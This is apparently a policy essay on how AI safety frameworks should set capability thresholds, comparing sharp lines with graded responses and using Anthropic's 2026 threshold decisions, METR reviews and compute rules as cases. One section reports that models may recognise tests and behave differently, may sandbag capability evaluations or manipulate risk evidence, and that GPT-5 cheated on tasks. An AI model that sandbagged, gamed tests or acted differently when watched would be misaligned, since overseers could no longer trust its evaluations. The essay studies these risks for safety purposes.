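where *r* is the manager's dislike of risk, *c* is how quickly effort becomes more costly, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If *r* × *c* × *σ*² is 1, the share is a half. Doubling the noise lowers it to a fifth, so a noisier indicator calls for a gentler slope.

AI developers can test a model repeatedly during training and adjust as they go, so their situation is closer to Holmström and Milgrom's setting than to Mirrlees's. But Holmström and Milgrom's result assumes that the contract covers everything that matters. They later showed, in 1991, that strong rewards for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones, much as mortgage lenders neglected what the credit score left out.

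### Hidden and random lines

A regulator could keep a sharp response but hide the line. Suppose it secretly picks a line at random between 90 and 110. Lowering its reading by one point then cuts a developer's chance of being over the line by 1 in 20, which is worth 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. The developer therefore shifts its reading by 0.4 points, the same as on the ramp. Hiding the line is attractive when the regulator cannot apply a response in part, such as halting a training run.

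Keeping the line secret has several drawbacks. If danger begins at 100, a line set at 109 would let through a dangerous model at 108. The regulator could instead pick the line from a range of 80 to 100, but that would restrict more harmless models. Secrecy would also leave developers without a fixed point to plan for and rivals without one to agree on. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew only a wide range for the threshold all failed to avoid the loss.

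A secret line may not stay secret either. If a developer can submit altered readings and learn each time whether it has passed, it can halve the range in which the line could lie with every attempt, narrowing 20 points to about 0.6 in five attempts. Drawing a new line each time prevents this but lets the developer resubmit until it passes. A reading of 100 passes half the time, so the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 97%. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts.

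Developers might also suspect the regulator of choosing the line after seeing the reading. To allay that suspicion, the regulator could give the line to an independent party before the reading and publish it afterwards. It could instead publish the line in advance and audit a random selection of readings. If a false reading saves the developer 8 and auditors catch one in four false readings, the fine has to be at least 32 to deter it.

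### Measuring which gaming does more harm

Bunching shows where companies respond to a line, but not how much damage this does. Studies of what happens to the companies afterwards come closer to measuring it. Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva (2022), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance*, matched companies that breached a covenant with companies that had a similar risk of a breach but avoided one. They found that breaches are costly for shareholders, because lenders appear to use the rights a breach gives them to make repayment more likely. The harm to lenders from false readings would be clearer if researchers separated companies that avoided a breach through accounting from those that reduced their risk.

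A large lender could compare a sharp threshold with a graded response directly by randomly assigning some borrowers a single debt limit and others an interest rate that rises with their debt. Independent auditors would then measure how much each group had distorted its accounts, and the lender would compare its eventual losses on the two groups.

For AI, an independent body could retest models with questions that the developers had not seen. Suppose gaming is the only source of error in the original readings, and the retest has a standard error of 4 points. Under the step, gaming would have shifted four-fifths of the models reading within a point below the line, and the average gap between the two tests would be 1.6 points. Retesting about 49 such models would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Under the ramp, the gap would be only 0.4 points, and the same chance of detection would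 require about 784 models. Finding no gaming under a graded rule would therefore be weak evidence of its absence unless the regulator had retested hundreds of models.

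## Reading AI capability against a line: error and pressure

AI developers often cannot tell which side of a line a model is on, whereas lenders know a borrower's credit score exactly, even when they disagree about what it means. The people who judge where the model falls also usually work for the company that would pay for the response. Anthropic has faced this difficulty twice, first over biological weapons and then over the speed of its own research.

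### A model that nobody could place

Anthropic's first biological threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the model couldn't do this. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

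Poor scores in quick tests had supported the argument that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) explained, when it announced a new version of its policy, that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. Passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high, because a model can know a great deal about viruses and still fail to help a beginner complete the laboratory work. Anthropic called the gap between the arguments for low and high risk a "zone of ambiguity".

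The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to narrow that gap. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, described it as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. More than nine months after the safeguards took effect, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

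A hypothetical trial shows how easily this can happen. Forty novices attempt a harmless version of the work with AI, and 40 attempt it without. Five succeed with AI and two without, a difference of 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 20 points. If the company had set its line at an increase of 5 points, this result would be consistent with a model well below the line or far above it. A larger trial with the same success rates would need about 960 people in each group to show that the increase was more than 5 points.

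Nobody knows whether the safeguards of May 2025 were a response to a false alarm, but the decision to adopt them still looks right. Anthropic considered the burden of putting them in place reasonable, and under the treatment threshold doctors use, a response that imposes little burden is worthwhile against a very harmful danger even when that danger is fairly unlikely.

The ambiguity did more damage outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. This is a setback for the idea that a sharp threshold gives rivals a point on which to agree. Barrett and Dannenberg's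 groups cooperated when everyone knew where the threshold was, but Anthropic could not tell where it was even for a model it had built.

A graded rule would have let Anthropic tighten its safeguards gradually as its models passed more of the quick tests. But a graded rule needs an indicator that keeps rising with the danger. If one model scores 95% on a test and its successor scores 98%, the score has little room left to rise. A graded rule based on that score would hold the response almost level while the danger might still be increasing. A threshold at 90% would at least have triggered the full response before the test stopped distinguishing between models. The problem extends beyond biology. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

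### What "twice as fast" means

Anthropic's second case concerns the pace of AI progress itself. If AI systems do enough of the research that produces their successors, other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a set of models that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

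- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

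Double the rate means making two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, each year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the effectiveness of each unit. A normal year therefore multiplies effective computing power by 9, and a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

This is much harder to achieve than doubling the productivity of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains the difference in two steps that also work with the policy's numbers (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). First, if computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to contribute the other factor of 27, which is 3³, or three years of normal improvement in one. Second, researchers also need computers for their experiments. If computers and researchers' work matter equally, tripling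 the pace of discovery without more computers takes 3², or nine, times as much work.

Cotra's own estimate is about ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

By the same arithmetic, when AI first doubles researchers' productivity, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. A line set at a doubling would therefore trigger a response much earlier if it measured productivity rather than overall progress. Productivity may give more warning, but it is harder to measure and easier for enthusiastic staff to exaggerate.

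### The readings in 2026

METR had already criticised how Anthropic measured its progress towards automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer choices too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the report for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

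Faster progress alone does not meet the threshold. Progress up to Mythos Preview in April was more than twice as fast as the earlier trend, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Anthropic could not publish the details outsiders would need to check this, because the research was commercially sensitive.

In August, Anthropic published another risk report. AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". A private version, which METR was allowed to read, was much less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than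 too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of the indicators.

METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than a factor of 2", which is as true of 1.1 as it is of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

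METR also made its own estimate. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

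The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Progress at Anthropic had also been relatively slow during the baseline period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. If the right baseline were a fifth faster, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

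It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's staff guessed about 80% by October, but were very unsure. If only AI's share of the increase counted, a pace of 1.9 would become 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Anthropic's policy doesn't make this adjustment and requires only that AI could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. An 80% share would easily meet that requirement.

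People who could see only released models had reason to estimate lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at about 1.7 before counting the recent internal models. The public record also fitted a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by ordinary progress, an explanation that the internal models made much less likely. Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

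### Crossing the line by forecast

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later the company declared as much, though on different grounds.

Anthropic made the declaration in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it revised twice in about two weeks. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", and not on anything its current models had shown. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

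The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so a rule based only on observed progress would take effect late.

However, a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score, which anyone can compare with a threshold, at least in principle. Anthropic treated this threshold as crossed because it expected to cross it, but did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not publish forecasts for future models either, so investors and rivals have to take Anthropic's word. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could use the same freedom to forecast slower progress.

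### What a graded rule would have required at 1.97

Under a sharp threshold at 2, a reading of 1.97 has the same effect as a reading of 1.1. The table compares this threshold with two other rules. One has four levels, at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, each adding a quarter of the full response. The other is a ramp that begins at the normal pace of 1 and reaches the full response at 2.

| Reading | Where it comes from | Step | Four levels | Ramp |
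|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative methods | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.4 | METR's index with all developers' models | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of the index | 0 | 75% | 90% |
| 1.97 | Anthropic's private report in August | 0 | 75% | 97% |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the ramp, Anthropic would have had to make nearly the full response in August, almost three months before it declared that it had met the threshold. It would also have had to calculate a number. "Less than a factor of 2" is enough to determine the response under a step, but a ramp requires very different responses at 1.1 and 1.97. The whole rule would have depended on the figure that METR had to work out from a private document.

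It is less clear what 97% of the response would have been. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a published risk report that at least one independent expert reviews. Record-keeping can cover a growing share of the work, but an expert either reviews a report or doesn't. Most of these measures are better introduced in steps than increased continuously. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its policy, where it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, with less demanding versions of the same measures.

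A ramp would not have resolved the larger disagreement about method. Going from 1.97 to 2.00 changes the response by only 3% of the full response, but going from 1.4 to 1.9 changes it by half. A company that wanted to do less would argue for including other developers' models in the index instead of arguing about whether it had reached 2.

A company can also make a step less sensitive to small differences by basing it on the probability that the line has been crossed instead of on the best estimate. If METR's confidence interval is treated as a rough guide to the odds, an estimate of 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. By the treatment threshold, a 40% chance justifies the response if it would do at least one and a half times as much good when the danger is real as it would do harm when it isn't. With the same spread, estimates of 1.97 and 2.00 give chances of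 about 47% and 50%. It would be strange for a company to do nothing at 47% and everything at 50%, unless the response's expected benefit and harm happened to balance somewhere between the two.

### Pressure on the people who judge

Measurement error alone should push readings up about as often as down, but pressure on the people who interpret them usually favors whichever answer costs the company less.

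Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards would be good enough. Before Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it decided that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds for weapons or automated research. The safeguards at those levels were widely understood to include protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as disruptive. Karnofsky did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls, but had felt the pressure and wished it weren't there.

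The first part of this testimony is more persuasive than the second. An employee has little to gain from admitting that a company's risk assessments were under pressure. But Karnofsky advised on those assessments, so is not a neutral judge of them. Karnofsky had also spent about a year pushing for the policy change, and the pressure was one of the arguments for it.

METR's reviews offer a limited outside check. Some of the faults it found in Anthropic's reports made the company look further from its threshold, such as the missing answer counted as a "no" and the vague "less than a factor of 2". Others, such as the survey's small sample, had no obvious direction, so the faults are weak evidence of bias. The safeguards of May 2025 and the declaration of November 2026 were also decisions that went against the company's apparent interest.

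The November declaration is less impressive than it looks, because by then crossing the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to a pause, so admitting it had much milder consequences. Companies also have a reason to be candid about risks in a prospectus, since investors can sue over important omissions. Still, the episode fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest reporting would be easier without severe self-imposed consequences. It also fits the earlier model of gaming, in which cutting the burden of the response to a quarter halves the largest shift worth making. This favours rules that add requirements in small steps, as long as the steps eventually add up to enough.

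Pressure can also affect the judgement that a response is complete. Some Anthropic staff believed that the third-level security standard meant stopping even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights. Others thought it excluded such insiders. Karnofsky thought the first aim was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably met the second even without some of its main new controls. A company could therefore be far from compliant or already compliant, depending on who read the standard. A graded response makes this problem worse, because someone has to decide what counts as 40% of the standard as well as what counts as all of it.

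Critics outside the companies think the incentives have distorted the frameworks from the start. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed policies from five developers. None of the policies stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. The three critics, who believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, argue that companies have a strong motive not to produce an honest estimate of total risk, because it would discourage investors and alarm policymakers.

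Collman and colleagues also object to the way companies describe test results. A developer will write about safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk when it means models it has assessed as posing one. A test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do, and later users may get more from it by prompting it better or training it further. Collman and colleagues therefore see a result below the line as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and think companies are wrong to treat it as a maximum. This is a fair warning about long practical tasks, but quick tests can overstate a model's ability. Anthropic's models passed most of the easy biology tests, but nobody could show that they could help a novice build a weapon.

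### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort its own test results. Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This matters a great deal for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by following rules even when breaking them would be useful.

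A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently. If it does behave differently, the effect on the results can be very large. For example, a model might break the rules in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If the test scenarios aroused suspicion 90% of the time, testers would see it break the rules in 0.5% of cases. In ordinary use, if it suspected nothing, the rate would be 5%, ten times as high.

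Capability tests face a different risk, known as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. There is less evidence on this risk. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and concluded that it was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The same review found many cases in which GPT-5 had cheated on its tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Unlike sandbagging, undetected cheating would have made the model look more capable than it was.

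GPT-5 is now an old model, and METR expected at the time that its approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable ones. The approach also depends on a model's reasoning being informative. If models become harder to monitor, not seeing any sandbagging will be less reassuring.

Repeating a test reduces random error but not deliberate underperformance. If a single reading on the imaginary capability index has a standard error of 4 points, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of only 0.4. But if the model holds back 10 points every time, that average will be very precise and 10 points too low. Testers have to address the cause, for example by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by briefly training a copy of the model on the task and checking whether its score rises more than so little training should allow.

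Anthropic also warns in its policy that, by the time AI dramatically accelerates research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company would then be relying on its models to help judge how dangerous those models were.

### Staying under a compute line

Compute seems to avoid these problems, because a developer can count the calculations in a training run and the model can't affect the total, but the developer chooses the size of the run in advance and could keep it just below the line. There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer doing this to escape regulation under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations or California's of 10²⁶. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since many developers don't publish their figures and a smaller run nearly always has a business reason as well. The temptation is probably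 greatest for companies somewhat behind the leaders, which can build a competitive product just under a line.

A compute count can understate a model's capability even if no developer is trying to avoid the threshold. Anthropic's policy gives an illustrative growth rate in which better methods make each calculation three times as effective every year. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations each year always stays below California's threshold. At that growth rate, its model after two years would be as capable as one that would have needed 8.1 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, more than eight times the threshold.

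Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers. Counting only the small model's own training leaves out most of the computing that made it capable. A training count also omits computing power used after training, even though a finished model can often solve harder problems if it works longer or if many copies work together.

Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. An official who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have had no sign that progress had roughly doubled.

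Making legal duties rise gradually with compute would remove most of the incentive to stop just below a threshold. If duties rose with the logarithm of compute, from none at 10²⁵ operations to the full set at 10²⁷, cutting a training run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would reduce a developer's duties by about 4% of the full set. Under California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same cut would remove the model from the law's coverage. Neither rule would account for capability gained from better methods, training on other models' answers, or more time to work on a task.

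### Which errors a slope absorbs

How much a slope helps depends mainly on how large the error is relative to the slope's width. The table shows how the original step at 100 and ramp from 90 to 110 apply to a model whose true level is 108 on the imaginary index.

| Reading too low by | Response under the step | Response under the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 90% |
| 3 points | 100% | 75% |
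| 10 points | 0 | 40% |
| 20 points | 0 | 0 |

In this example, an error of 3 points doesn't change the response under the step, because the model still scores above the line, but it slightly reduces the response under the ramp. An error of 10 points removes the whole response under the step and a bit more than half of it under the ramp. With an error of 20 points, neither rule requires any response.

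Disputes such as 1.97 against 2.00 involve small errors right beside a threshold, where a graded response is clearly better. The choice between METR's methods introduces a medium-sized error, which a graded response makes less harmful but not harmless. A model that deliberately underperforms is the worst case, because the error it causes has no particular limit. If it can lower its score at will and has a reason to avoid restrictions, it can score below the point where a graded response begins as easily as it can score below a sharp threshold. Both designs also fail when a biology test has run out of difficult questions, since no formula can recover information that the test didn't collect.

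A graded response can both ease and add to the pressure on staff who assess AI capability. It lowers the stakes of any single judgement, which should make it easier for them to report an awkward result. But they are always near a point where a slightly lower reading would save money, and a habit of rounding down could go unnoticed for years.

A developer could reduce that discretion under either design by fixing the method before it sees the results. For research acceleration, it would specify the index, the baseline period, the models to include and how to treat missing answers. An outside evaluator would then calculate and publish the number, which would have been 1.97 in August, even if the evidence behind it had to stay private.

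## When capability keeps rising: timing, moving lines and limits on pace

Even an accurate evaluation describes only the model tested, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time new safeguards are ready. A trigger therefore has to be set below the dangerous level of capability, and how far below depends on how fast capability is rising.

### How early a trigger must fire

Suppose capability rises by *g* points a year on some index. Safeguards take *L* years to put in place, and the developer runs its tests every *T* years. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the line at one test. Nobody looks again for *T* years, and the safeguards arrive *L* years after that. Capability meanwhile rises by *g* × (*L* + *T*). A reading may also be too low, so the rule needs an allowance for error:

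buffer = *g* × (*L* + *T*) + *z* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard error of the test, and *z* depends on how sure the developer wants to be that a low reading won't delay the trigger. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If safeguards take six months, tests happen every three months and the standard error is 2 points, the buffer is 14 × 0.75 + 1.645 × 2, or about 14 points. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the buffer rises to about 24. Only the 14-point growth rate comes from data, and the other inputs are assumptions. Nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular score on this index.

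A 14-point buffer is large, equal to about a year of progress at the original growth rate. Up to three months of that can pass before the next test, so safeguards that take six months to build will usually be ready three to six months earlier than necessary. A developer can shrink the buffer in several ways, and the table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Buffer at 14 points a year | Buffer at 28 points a year |
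|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| Halve the standard error to 1 point | 12.1 | 22.6 |
| Test every month | 11.5 | 19.6 |
| Cut the lead time to three months | 10.3 | 17.3 |
| Cut the lead time to one month | 8.0 | 12.6 |

With these numbers, better tests help least. A developer that prepares its safeguards in advance and needs only a month to switch them on can cope with doubled growth with a smaller buffer than it had originally.

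The formula assumes that capability rises steadily, but developers improve their models in jumps. The buffer should be at least as large as the biggest jump anyone expects between tests, and testing a model partway through training makes those jumps smaller.

A ramp also lags behind. Suppose the imaginary index used earlier also rises by 14 points a year, and the ramp still runs from 90 to 110. If testing and preparation again take nine months, the safeguards in place can be the ones that suited a model 10.5 points weaker, which on a 20-point ramp is a shortfall of about half the full response. At 28 points a year the lag is 21 points, so a model could reach 110, where the full response is required, before any of it was in place. As with a step, the remedy is to start earlier. One advantage of a ramp is that its first measures are often quick ones, such as extra monitoring, which need not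 wait for the slow ones.

Staged levels give enough warning only if they are far enough apart in time. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. Under the assumptions above, a developer that began preparing for Critical when its models reached High could have been two months late.

### When the growth rate changes

A buffer that was large enough last year can be too small this year. If capability starts growing twice as fast and the developer keeps its 14-point buffer, the safeguards could arrive four and a half months after the danger does.

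OpenAI's data show that a trend can change abruptly. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers track how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, which is called loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A buffer based on the old rate would have covered about a seventh of the improvement that followed.

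The faster progress may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress could slow again once that backlog is used up. A developer setting a buffer would still have needed to allow for the burst, since it leaves as little time to prepare as a lasting acceleration would.

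The measure itself has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. A more serious problem for a trigger rule is that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through training after pretraining, so a trigger tied to loss would have registered almost none of that improvement.

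Other indicators bent at different times, or not at all:

- METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's original estimate had this length doubling every seven months, while models from 2024 onwards doubled it about every three and a half.
- Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress from around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its metrics, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.
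- According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that Epoch's index does not show the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Individual companies can also depart from the industry's trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may have been a late arrival of the gains from reasoning models, and not mainly the work of AI researchers, as METR's staff guessed. Either way, Anthropic's growth roughly doubled while an industry average would have shown a much smaller increase, so a company should set its buffer from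 its own growth rate.

Noticing a change in the growth rate also takes time. Suppose growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and each test has a standard error of 2 points. Two readings three months apart give an estimate of the growth rate with a standard error of about 11 points a year, which is too large to reveal the doubling. A third reading, at six months, cuts this to just under 6, and the doubling starts to become detectable. By then, as much time has passed as the safeguards take to build. METR had a similar problem. In its original report on task lengths, it mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points to support it.

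It is safer to base the buffer on a high estimate of growth than on the best estimate. If growth could plausibly be 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, the range METR's staff gave for Anthropic, the buffer in the example would be between 17 and 35 points. A company that chose 35 would be preparing for the danger more than two years ahead if growth stayed at 14 points a year. Few companies would start a burdensome response that early, which is another reason to have the safeguards ready before the trigger fires.

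### Compute lines that stand still

Legislators have mostly written fixed numbers into law. When the EU settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶, the threshold California uses.

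Whether this growth is a fault depends on the purpose of the line. If models trained with that much computing power are dangerous, a law that covers 200 of them is working. If the line was meant to pick out the handful that deserve the closest attention, officials with a fixed budget will give each model less attention.

The same threshold also becomes too lax as methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example, the EU would have to lower its threshold to a ninth of the original after two years to keep covering the same level of ability, but raise it to keep covering the same number of models. No revision can do both, so legislators have to decide whether to regulate a level of danger or a group of companies.

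The EU AI Act makes its threshold fairly easy to revise. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the models above it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 is harder to revise. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

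### Lines that move with the frontier

Regulators can avoid constantly revising a line by defining it relative to the best models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for "frontier" systems, which they define as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend a basic audit for all of these and a deeper one for the companies closest to the frontier. Kumar and Manning tested a similar rule for compute. They expected a law covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

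This suits audits, since there are few qualified auditors and the newest models are the most likely to surprise them. But it is a poor way to define danger, because under the one-year rule a model that leads the field today will leave the group in about a year, when it will be just as useful to an attacker and probably cheaper. The width of the group also changes with the pace of progress. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, "a year behind" means 14 points behind, and if that rate doubles, it means 28.

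If a rule compares each new model only with the tools already available, capability can rise a long way without triggering it. Suppose the rule requires stronger safeguards for any model at least 5 points more capable than those tools, and each new model adds 4 points. No model triggers the rule, but after ten of them capability has risen by 40 points. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by using a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for faster research similarly uses the pace of research before AI gave significant help.

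A law could use both an absolute threshold to determine which models need safeguards, however old they are, and a relative threshold to determine which companies get the closest inspection.

### Planning backwards from a flood

Flood planners have worked out a more flexible approach. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan in 2012. The agency had to protect London for the rest of the century without knowing how far the sea would rise. Its working estimate was a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, with a worst case of 2.7 metres. Defences built for the estimate could have left the city exposed to flooding, but preparing for the worst case at once could have wasted billions of pounds.

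The planners instead worked out how far the water level could rise before each measure, such as higher walls, a modified Thames Barrier or a new barrier downstream, would fail. They then counted back from that point to allow time to design, approve and build the next measure, so the trigger for a decision comes long before the failure. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan every five years. After its first full review, it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

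The buffer formula gives the same kind of answer. Suppose a barrier can cope with a rise of one metre, a replacement takes 30 years, and planners review the evidence every five years. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, they must decide when it has risen by 65 centimetres; at 15 millimetres a year, they must decide at 47.5 centimetres. The limit stays at one metre, but the point at which they must act changes with the rate. An AI safety framework could do this too, by requiring work to begin once the forecast time to a dangerous capability falls below the lead time, whatever the current score.

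Planners can also keep options open cheaply, for instance by reserving land for a future barrier. An AI developer might similarly build a high-security computing centre before any model needs it, which would shorten the lead time at a modest early cost.

Tide gauges measure the sea at London very precisely, and engineers know how high the city's walls are. AI developers lack both advantages, but unlike London's planners, they can slow the rise they are planning for.

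### Setting a speed limit

The buffer formula can be turned round to give the fastest safe pace:

*g* = (buffer − *z* × *σ*) ÷ (*L* + *T*)

With the original 14-point buffer, capability can grow by up to 14 points a year if the safeguards take six months. If they take a full year, the limit falls to 8.4 points a year.

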